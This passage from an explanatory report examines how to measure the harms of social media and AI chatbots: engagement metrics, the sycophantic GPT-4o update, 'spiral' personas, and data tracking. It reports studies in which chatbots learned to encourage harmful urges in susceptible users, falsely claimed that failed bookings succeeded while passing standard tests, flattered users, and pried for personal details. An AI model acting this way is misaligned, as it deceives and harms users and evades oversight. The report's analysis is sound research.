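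These results limit what an investigator can learn from individual choices. Usage figures and the payment people want for quitting alone both reflect choices made while everyone else keeps using the app. The ordinary deactivation experiment has the same limit, because a few volunteers quit while their friends carry on. Both groups in the trial are still surrounded by users, so comparing them misses any harm that comes from that. The experiment measures what a person deciding whether to quit needs to know, but it can mislead a government deciding whether to ban the app. To inform that decision, researchers would do better to assign whole schools or campuses to quit and compare them with others that did not.

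The dollar figures are uncertain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and some refused because they didn't want to miss out. Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft sampled only 25 people who did not use Instagram, so the figure of 56% is little more than a guess. The participants who considered the Instagram shutdown put its chances at about 45% on average. This probably makes the estimates too cautious, because the people who thought a shutdown more likely valued Instagram's existence even less.

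The answers are not entirely consistent, either. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week shutdown on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. A month's break with one's friends may be more attractive than abolition. To check whether students would object to any phone app when asked in this way, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. People were glad to have those, and only 5% wanted a world without them.

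### Social pressure and chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated the campus-wide experiment for chatbots, so only the individual measure is available, and it has the weakness just described. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The choice was hypothetical, and nobody was paid to stop. The average value was $124.50, but half of users would have stopped for about $11. The 12% who refused even $500 account for nearly half of the average, so here too the average describes hardly anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out effects such as addiction and loss of expertise.

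The study most similar to the social media one, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), concerns teenagers' schoolwork. The researchers asked American parents what they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents offered over 60% more at the highest level than at the lowest. Half of the 993 parents in the main experiment also read that students in one trial had scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning after a semester with unrestricted AI. This made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they offered just as much for the subscription. They were also more likely than the other parents to say they would prefer that no student used AI (57% compared with 44%).

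These parents seem to be in a trap like the one on campus, having to choose between their child's marks now and the child's abilities later. The evidence is weaker, though, because the question about a world where no student used AI had no money at stake, and parents' fears don't show what happens to their children. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. That question was hypothetical too, and someone might say yes because they worry about jobs, without feeling any pressure to use a chatbot.

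The pressure to use an AI product because others do probably varies by product. A student or programmer who avoids general assistants competes with people who use them. Someone who avoids companion apps misses very little, because other people's conversations with them are private, so people are less likely to feel trapped into using these apps. For companion apps, harm to users' partners and friends deserves more attention.

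### Who gains

Calling a relationship parasitic requires saying who or what gains from it. The company is the obvious beneficiary, but users may gain more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the annual benefit to American users at $172 billion, while the main chatbot companies earned an estimated $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. If those figures were right and complete, the relationship would be mutualistic on average.

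A model is a less natural candidate for the party that gains, since it is a file of numbers that ordinary conversation doesn't change. It could gain only the way a gene does, by lasting longer or being copied more. OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to gaining this way. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), by Adele Lopez, reports that when OpenAI retired the model in August 2025, users campaigned within days to bring it back, and an OpenAI employee said GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages he received.

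Many of those cases involve a persona, a character that a chatbot plays consistently, often with its own name. Around April 2025, some users began posting on behalf of personas that claimed to be conscious and wrote mystically about spirals. They shared "seeds", which are prompts that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which are saved descriptions that let a persona continue on another model.

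Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) applies the biology of parasites to these spiral personas. Douglas thinks the parasite is the pattern of text that passes between models and people, rather than the model or the persona. On this view, the persona is a symptom of the pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. If so, a persona's kindness is not evidence that it is safe. A pattern might spread because it produces personas that are affectionate or beg not to be deleted, regardless of what happens to the people who look after them.

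Douglas's main argument links harm to the way a pattern spreads. A biological parasite can often reproduce faster by taking more from its host, but if the host dies too soon, the parasite dies before it spreads. How much harm it can do therefore depends on how long it needs the host. Douglas distinguishes four routes:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
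| A long private relationship | To keep coming back for months | Low |
| Posting on Reddit, Discord and similar sites | To function long enough to post and persuade | Higher |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | To upload it once | Highest of the routes through people |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No pressure to spare people |

Personas that get people to post a lot should therefore do more harm than those that people keep to themselves. Researchers could test this by following users of both kinds of persona. But "low" harm in this argument means only that the user stays functional enough to return. Someone who has dropped all his friends for an AI partner still meets that condition, and Douglas warns of personas that win as much devotion as possible without quite causing a breakdown. He also points out a gap in the argument about posting, since a user's public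 breakdown attracts attention and may help the pattern spread.

Douglas made four predictions. Distinct strains should appear, each suited to one route and one kind of user. Features that help a pattern spread, such as demands for memory and for AI rights, should persist, while decorative ones, such as spirals, change over time. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should replace them within months. Harm should split into many mild cases and some severe ones, with few in between. He called the first the most testable. Personas that still looked alike in late 2026, or single personas that spread by several routes at once, would count against his account.

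It is now late 2026, and no systematic survey of strains seems to exist. The cases that CivAI published in March don't favour the first prediction. Similar personas turned up in seeds, on Reddit forums, in manifestos meant for training data and in coded exchanges between chatbots, and one decoded exchange included quotas for posts on X, Reddit and Medium together. But most of this material dates from 2025, so it mainly describes the starting point for the predicted changes.

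Suppression has not gone as predicted so far. The strongest countermeasure was the retirement of GPT-4o. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking then stopped posting about spirals, although users can recreate the personas on Gemini, Claude and other models. Some of those account holders may have continued in private, where Douglas expects to find the milder strains, and a count of public posts would miss them. For the same reason, the prediction about mild and severe cases remains untested.

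Commenters on Douglas's post raised a more basic objection, that natural selection did not make these personas. Companies train the models and copy the result exactly, without the small inherited errors that evolution depends on. One commenter suggested that training had simply rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk because some users love it, and that the seeds and spores were superficial. Douglas replied that the process might resemble cultural evolution, in which people vary and copy recipes or customs without knowing why they work.

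His reply is partly fair, because what spreads in his account is text, and people do alter text as they pass it on. But the cases look more like a fault in one product than an epidemic. Lopez traces the vast majority of them to GPT-4o, which readily produced spiral talk without a seed, and she found that the behaviour usually arose spontaneously. When many people fall ill after eating at the same restaurant, investigators check the kitchen before looking for an infection passing between diners. To show that spiral personas are contagious, researchers would need to find that people who see a seed are more likely to develop such a persona than similar people who use the same model but never see a seed.

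## Measuring attention and whether a product is built to capture it

Attention is the easiest thing to measure among all that a product takes from its users, because the company's servers log every visit. Most companies track some version of these engagement metrics:

| Metric | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or monthly active users | People who use the product at least once in a day or month | How much they use it. Someone who opens the app by mistake counts the same as someone who stays for five hours |
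| Session length | Minutes between opening the product and leaving it | Whether the person was paying attention, or meant to stay that long |
| Messages per conversation | Messages the user sends before stopping | Whether the user enjoyed the exchange or kept repeating a question the chatbot got wrong |
| Retention | The share of new users who are active on a given later day, often the 30th | Why they came back, and what happened to those who didn't |

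Average use can also rise without anybody using the product more. Suppose 50 people use an app for 10 minutes a day and 50 use it for an hour, so the average is 35 minutes. If half of the light users leave, the average among those who remain rises to about 43 minutes. An investigator should therefore follow a fixed group of people and count those who quit as spending zero minutes.

More use does not by itself show harm. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a Los Angeles court in February 2026 that he assumes people use a thing more when it is valuable to them (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). That is often true. Someone who moves abroad, for example, will use a translation app more and be glad of it. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions can lengthen just as much because the content is harder to stop watching. Telling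 these cases apart requires asking the users.

### Endorsed and regretted time

Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on an app and call 70% of that time well spent. After a redesign they spend 39 minutes and call 50% of it well spent.

| Minutes per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 39 |
| Endorsed | 21 | 19.5 |
| Regretted | 9 | 19.5 |

The company could truthfully report that use grew by 30%, even though its users get slightly less time they value and more than twice as much time they regret. The amount of time they value would have held steady only if they still called at least 54% of the 39 minutes well spent.

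With 1,000 independent answers before the redesign and 1,000 after, and accurate records of total time, the margin of error on each change is about 1.5 minutes. The survey would clearly detect the 10.5-minute rise in regretted time, but it might miss the 1.5-minute fall in endorsed time.

Results also depend on how researchers ask. If they ask at the end of each visit and average over visits, they give long sessions too little weight. A woman who makes three five-minute visits she values and one 24-minute visit she regrets values 75% of her visits but only 38% of her minutes. Researchers should weight each answer by the length of the visit. They should also offer a neutral option, because otherwise they will count time that people don't much care about as regretted.

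Regret is a warning sign, but harm depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time. They lost little if the extra nine minutes replaced time on another app they regret just as much, and more if they replaced sleep. Without a randomised comparison of the old and new designs, the increase might have come from something else, such as an election or the school holidays.

### Statements and internal documents

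A rise in the time users regret spending on a product could be an accident, so an investigator has to look at how the company makes decisions to find out whether it built the product to capture attention. Engineers may train a system directly to increase use. They may also train it for something else and then release whichever version brings people back most often, which increases use more slowly. Or managers may set a target for minutes of use and let staff decide how to meet it.

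Even fully knowing a system's training objective would not be enough to predict how it behaves. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. The system may never act on that incentive, for instance because it had too little data or training to discover the behaviour. Conversely, a language model can learn manipulative habits by imitating internet text, even though its objective does not mention influencing anyone. They conclude that one has to examine the whole training setup, including the data.

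Company statements are the easiest evidence to get but the weakest, since companies choose what to publish. Internal documents are better evidence because people wrote them to get work done. Zuckerberg told Congress that Instagram's staff did not have goals for increasing the time people spend on it. At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer produced documents that seemed to contradict this, including an email in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by 12% over three years. Good Morning America dates the email to 2016. Zuckerberg replied that the company used to have such goals but had since dropped them in favour of usefulness. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that another email from 2016, an exhibit in a separate trial in Oakland, gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent".

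These emails are good evidence about 2016 but poor evidence about Instagram today. Some of the internal documents were also hard to interpret because they referred to "milestones". Zuckerberg denied trying to maximise time spent, and Quartz describes a long argument over whether a milestone is the same as a goal. A milestone was in effect a goal if a team's bonuses or the launch of a feature depended on reaching it, and a forecast if the company only used it to plan how many servers to buy.

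In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and awarded the plaintiff $3 million (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). An investigator can't learn from the verdict how much weight Instagram's ranking formula now gives to time spent.

Lawyers also choose which documents to show a jury, and a company with 10,000 memos will have some embarrassing ones. An investigator should ask for the complete record of a decision, not just the most damaging pages.

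### Product experiments

Companies test changes with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign their own users to version A or version B and compare the metrics for the two groups. The choice of metric reveals a lot about what the company wants.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, was unusually open about this. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, state that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. The company trained its chatbot in four steps:

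1. Engineers took an open language model, GPT-J, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.
2. They labelled replies in the app's logs automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it.
3. They trained a small reward model to predict those labels.
4. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies at each turn, and users saw the one with the highest score.

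At no point did anyone judge whether a reply was good for the person reading it. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In one experiment, Chai gave three versions of the reward model to separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
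| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that prolonged conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two is probably real. A company can therefore tune a chatbot to bring people back without making sessions much longer, and an investigator who measures only session length will miss this.

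Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. When Chai delayed replies by two seconds, conversations became 6% shorter. Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' wellbeing, so their experiment shows that Chai optimised for engagement but not whether this harmed users.

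Good metrics misled OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning.

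For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping it in check. As well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

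The update passed nearly every check that OpenAI ran. The company's standard test questions revealed no problems, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users in A/B tests preferred the launched version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that the model felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than these doubts and completed the launch on 25 April.

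People immediately complained about the model's absurd flattery. OpenAI changed its standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the restored version, from late March, was one of the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

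Thumbs ratings, preferences and return visits all measured whether people liked the model over a short period, and people probably did like it. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that the average user disliked the update, and the A/B tests may have been accurate. OpenAI's mistake was to assume that if users liked the model, it was good for them. The episode is fairly strong evidence that return visits counted in OpenAI's decision to launch. It is also evidence that the company would withdraw a version that increased return visits, at least under public pressure.

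### Comparing a feed with what people say they want

Outsiders can't usually see a company's experiments, but they can compare what an algorithm selects with what its users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made this comparison for 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

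Participants rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the chronological ones, with the SD measured across ratings of the chronological tweets. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower than the chronological political tweets. These expressed far more anger (0.75 SD) and made readers angrier (0.37 SD). Across all topics, the tweets the algorithm chose made readers feel slightly happier (0.12 SD).

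Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking than with chronological order. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm caters more to what people do than to what they say they want, particularly in politics. Overall, people thought the engagement-based feed was about as good as the chronological one, a milder result than many critics would expect. They gained little from the extra time, but that doesn't mean they regretted it.

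The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted most. It was less angry and partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore expose people to fewer views they disagree with. The third feed had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

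The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated each feed only once. The comparison may also understate the effect of engagement ranking, because ranking influences whom people follow and what people post, which changes the chronological feed over time. Twitter, now X, has since changed in many other ways, so these figures describe its feed in 2023. The method needs only a browser extension and a survey, and researchers could repeat it on any feed that also offers a chronological version.

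### When only a few users reward bad advice

An audit that averages over users can miss a system that treats a few of them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in a simulation how training on user feedback could produce such a system. Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot toward replies rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down, then collected new ratings.

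In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges, such as to take drugs or steal. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage those urges. In another setting, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The background text for the 2% included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Results were similar when the background text didn't mention gullibility, so the model only needed some cue that separated the two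 groups.

This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions didn't contain the cue. Adding safety examples improved scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing training conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but talked users out of the trip more often, which is harder to catch.

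A critic can fairly object that Williams and colleagues invented the susceptible users and made them reward terrible advice. They also relied on user ratings far more heavily than a company would. OpenAI combines ratings with many other signals, and its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the April update weakened that signal. The simulation shows that targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with real people.

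The GPT-4o update has since provided evidence from a real product for the simpler half of the argument. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the model's shift toward agreement. It describes a general change in tone rather than harm aimed at a susceptible few, although it found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Research on situational disempowerment has found that real users give higher approval ratings to conversations that may distort their judgement. The conditions for targeting therefore exist outside the simulation. An investigator could test for targeting by asking a chatbot the same question many times, changing only what the user's history suggests about them, and comparing the answers.

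### Testing a company's denial

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. It says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

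Both parts can be true, but return visits are also a form of engagement. In Chai's experiment, they rose sharply while conversations barely lengthened. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). A company can reach such targets by attracting new people or by getting existing users to come back more often, so the targets don't contradict the denial, but they do make it narrower than it sounds.

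The best test of whether a product is built to capture attention would be the company's record of launches. Most changes that make a chatbot more useful also bring people back, so an auditor can learn about the company's priorities only from cases where the two goals conflict. Suppose a company tested 200 changes in a year, and in 30 of them return visits and users' later reports of whether they got what they needed moved in opposite directions. The company's claim to put usefulness first would be hard to believe if it followed return visits in 25 of those 30 cases, and would deserve a good deal of trust if it followed the users' reports in 25. An auditor would need to see the changes the company rejected as well as those it launched, along with the reward signals used in training and their weights.

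Without that access, outsiders can only look for effects, such as messages that discourage users from leaving, and ask companies about individual features. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI began showing people a reminder during long sessions that asks whether it is a good time for a break, and promised to keep adjusting when and how it appears. The company could publish an A/B test of the reminder that reports how many people stopped, whether they were glad the next day that they had, and how often they came back that month. If people were glad to have stopped but came back less often, OpenAI's next adjustment to the reminder would help show whether it puts users' satisfaction ahead of return visits.

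## Measuring the data a product takes and what that costs people

Data collection is harder for users to notice than time spent on an app, because they can't see where their data goes. A man who asks a chatbot at 3 a.m. how to sleep before a court hearing discloses that he sleeps badly and is due in court. The web page may also send his email address to an advertising company, a model may infer that he is getting divorced, and the chatbot company may keep the conversation for five years. An investigator should measure disclosure, sharing, inference and retention separately, since a product can do well on one and badly on another.

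| Quantity | Usual method | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| What users disclose | Count personal details in real conversations | Whether the details are true |
| What the product collects without being told | Record the traffic leaving the user's browser | What happens on the company's own servers |
| What others can infer | Remove explicit details and have a model guess them | Whether the company makes such guesses |
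| What the company keeps, shares, trains on or uses for advertising | Read its privacy policies | Practices that the policies leave vague |

### What users disclose

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. A language model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. The flagged messages mostly concerned jobs and education (25%), habits (19%) and mental state (12%). People disclosed personal information at a nearly steady rate. On average, 52% of a user's flagged messages were in the first half of their history.

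Such percentages depend heavily on what researchers count. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit health information in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. In Zaman and Garimella's data, diagnoses, physical health and mental health together account for under 2% of all messages. The 21% is higher partly because a conversation counts if just one of its messages mentions health. It also includes diets and workout logs, which Zaman and Garimella probably filed under habits. Investigators comparing two products have to use the same unit and categories for both.

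Software that searches for names and phone numbers undercounts the personal information people disclose. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found such identifiers in 48% of translation requests, where few people would look for them, but the software missed details of drug habits and sexual preferences. Counting sensitive topics overcounts disclosure, because many people ask about an illness without saying that they have it. Only 51% of the health conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) included personal data. Donated chat histories probably understate disclosure, since people with the most to hide are least likely to donate.

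### Chatbots built to draw information out

How much people disclose depends partly on what the chatbot does. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different hidden instructions. One kind had no special instructions. A direct kind asked for personal information at every turn, and a "user-benefits" kind answered the user's question before asking. A reciprocal kind also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

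The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most personal details. The reciprocal chatbots collected fewer, but still far more than the ordinary ones. More than 90% of people who talked to any of the three kinds that sought personal details disclosed something, compared with 24% of people who saw a web form offering a more personal chat in return for their details.

Zhan and colleagues confirmed that 40 participants had given fake details, 33 of them to the pushier chatbots (direct or user-benefits) and only four to a reciprocal one. Participants saw the reciprocal chatbots as the least risky of those designed to draw out personal details, and trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones. Asking users whether a product draws out personal details would therefore miss the products that do it most skilfully.

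The trial shows what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to pry. It used open models and strangers in a single session, whereas companion apps offer similar sympathy for months. People also disclosed a lot about themselves in another trial, of relationship-seeking AI (models that act as if they want a personal bond with the user). Researchers could audit a commercial app by counting how often it asks for personal details it doesn't need for its answer.

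### What leaves the browser

In a traffic test, an investigator opens an account, types a distinctive phrase and records everything the browser sends out. Software then searches the recording for the phrase and the account's email address. It also searches for hashes, which are codes computed from text. The same email address always produces the same hash, so two companies can match a person without exchanging the address.

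Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten AI browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions about the page on screen. They asked each assistant to summarise pages on 20 websites, half of them private, such as a health portal and a tax site. Several assistants sent medical and university records to their own servers. Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number, and sent users' questions to Google Analytics. Harpa collected complete pages from all 20 sites, although its developer had promised in Chrome's extension store that it didn't collect user data.

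An assistant needs the text of a page to summarise it, so some of this collection was part of the service, but it doesn't need the contents of a tax form. Perplexity's assistant sent only the page's address to its own server, which then fetched the page. The server couldn't log in as the user, so it never retrieved private pages.

Chatbot websites leak data too. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots, and 17 sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent an identifier or web address for the conversation, and several sent the user's name or email address. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn also sent the question and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors saw. All three list some outside recipients in their privacy policies, but not Clarity.

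In a larger test in May 2026, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 of 42 chatbots, including some for health, law and education, sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' exact words. Much of this looks accidental, because trackers routinely collect the titles of web pages. On a news site the title is a headline, but a chatbot's title summarises what the user asked, so the tracker collects phrases like "anxiety medication" or "visa expired".

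Whether the data identifies someone depends on who receives it. ChatGPT's website sent conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, so neither company got both. For eight of the 13 general chatbots that leaked conversations, one company received both. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and email address together to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers before Bekos and colleagues ran their follow-up experiment.

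Jazlan and colleagues had tested ChatGPT in April without seeing it send titles, probably because they stopped after one prompt and the title comes later. Testers should therefore enter several prompts, switch between chats and delete one. Even then, the test shows only that a company received data, not what the company did with them. Gemini and Meta AI sent nothing to outside companies, but that result can mislead because their owners run two of the world's largest advertising businesses.

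### What a model can infer

Deleting what people say about themselves leaves plenty to go on. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 people from the rest. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases:

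| Attribute | Model's score | Score for always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

For country and gender, the first 5% of a history was typically enough. The country score is less alarming than it looks, because a user's language can make their country easy to guess, as when a Brazilian writes in Portuguese. The model correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, and it often took Pakistani and Nigerian users for Americans or Britons. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. These errors matter too. If an employer used such guesses to advertise engineering jobs to men, many women engineers would see the adverts and many older men might not.

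The extra exposure from a chatbot also depends on what other companies already know. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also guessed the same traits from Google searches. Chats revealed more about education and voting, while searches revealed more about income. For someone who has used Google for years, a chatbot may add less exposure than the raw scores suggest.

Some products store what they infer about users. ChatGPT's memory keeps details that users ask it to remember and others that it selects automatically, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), frontier models starting from three facts about an invented user inferred more than 120 attributes within eight rounds of conversation. This number is a rough guide because the models were instructed to retain old attributes and the pilot used only two invented users.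 Investigators could ask real users to export their stored memories and mark each one as true, false or unwelcome.

### What companies keep and use

Outsiders can't watch a company train a model, so they have to rely largely on its policies. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared 28 documents from six American developers. They describe the policies of May 2025, plus a change that Anthropic made that autumn:

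| Assistant | Trains on consumer chats by default | Opt-out | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Yes | Five years, or 30 days after opting out |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Yes, but the route is unclear | 18 months by default, three years if a person reviewed the chat |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes | For a limited time |
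| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary |
| Nova (Amazon) | Apparently | Not stated | Indefinitely |

All six also appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations. Business customers usually get the opposite default, with no training unless they agree to it. Microsoft excludes under-18s from training and Google asks teenagers to opt in, but OpenAI, Meta and Amazon appear to treat them like adults.

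ChatGPT uses conversations to choose its ads, and Copilot also carries advertising, according to Jazlan and colleagues. They cite an October 2025 news report that Meta planned to target ads using people's AI chats. Companion apps can be vaguer about how they use data. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the policies of Linky and Nomi allowed the use of data for "any purpose".

A company's privacy policy describes what the company permits itself to do with data, which may be more than it does. Investigators can monitor a product's network traffic to check whether the company shares more data than it admits, but they need access to its training data to check a promise not to train on chats. Companies often revise their policies, so investigators should save a copy on the day they test the product.

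### Putting a price on privacy

Economists try to express a loss of privacy in money so that they can compare it with a product's benefits. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gave 1,999 American users six choices between imaginary subscription plans. The plans varied at random in price and in whether staff read conversations, whether the company trained on them and whether answers contained sponsored content. If removing a feature attracts people as much as cutting the price by $3, avoiding that feature is worth $3 to them.

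By this measure, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their chats, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their chats from being used for training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review. Zou, who works at the company Profound, concludes that people worry more about human readers than about models. But about 60% of respondents didn't know whether their own assistant trained on their chats, which may partly explain why they would pay so little to prevent it. The analysis also leaves out choices in which people rejected both plans, and these may include the strongest objections.

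When a survey asks people to put a price on their data, their answers depend on who seems to own the data at the start. "What would you pay to stop us training on your chats?" implies that the company may use the chats unless the user pays, while "What would we have to pay you?" implies that they belong to the user. A student with $10 to spare can offer at most $10 in reply to the first question but can demand $100 in reply to the second. Most assistants train on chats by default, so the results of a survey that asks only what people would pay reflect the starting point that companies prefer.

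More than 80% of respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but such ratings don't measure what payment people would accept for their data. That amount can also depend on the setting. A data marketplace can make people more willing to share their data for little money, according to the title of *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025). Investigators should ask people both how sensitive they consider their data and what payment they would accept, and report the range of answers.

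Using real money helps researchers measure how much people value privacy. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to an AI assistant, then sold it to them at cost price if their bid was high enough. As in the TikTok experiment, people did best by answering honestly. Researchers could take bids for two versions of the same assistant, one trained on users' chats and one not, and use the difference as the price of privacy.

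### Counting later harms

People who name a price for their data today can't know what will happen to it. One way to estimate later harm is to multiply its probability by its cost. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes its chats, and one exposed user in ten then loses $2,000 to fraud or blackmail. Keeping a conversation costs its author an average of about 16 cents over 30 days, $2 over a year and $10 over five years. The $10 is an average across all users, of whom one in 200 loses $2,000 over the five years and the rest lose nothing.

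Tracing a loss to one company is hard because many companies hold the same personal data. Investigators can give each product a different email address and watch which addresses later receive scams or appear in leaked files.

Researchers should use a randomised trial to measure what targeted manipulation costs users. Half the users would get recommendations based on their chat history, and the rest would get ones based only on their current question. If the first group spends $30 more a month on things they later value at $24, targeting costs them $6 a month. Researchers shouldn't simply add such figures to the prices people state for privacy, because those prices may already include a fear of fraud or manipulation.

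### When one person's data reveals another's

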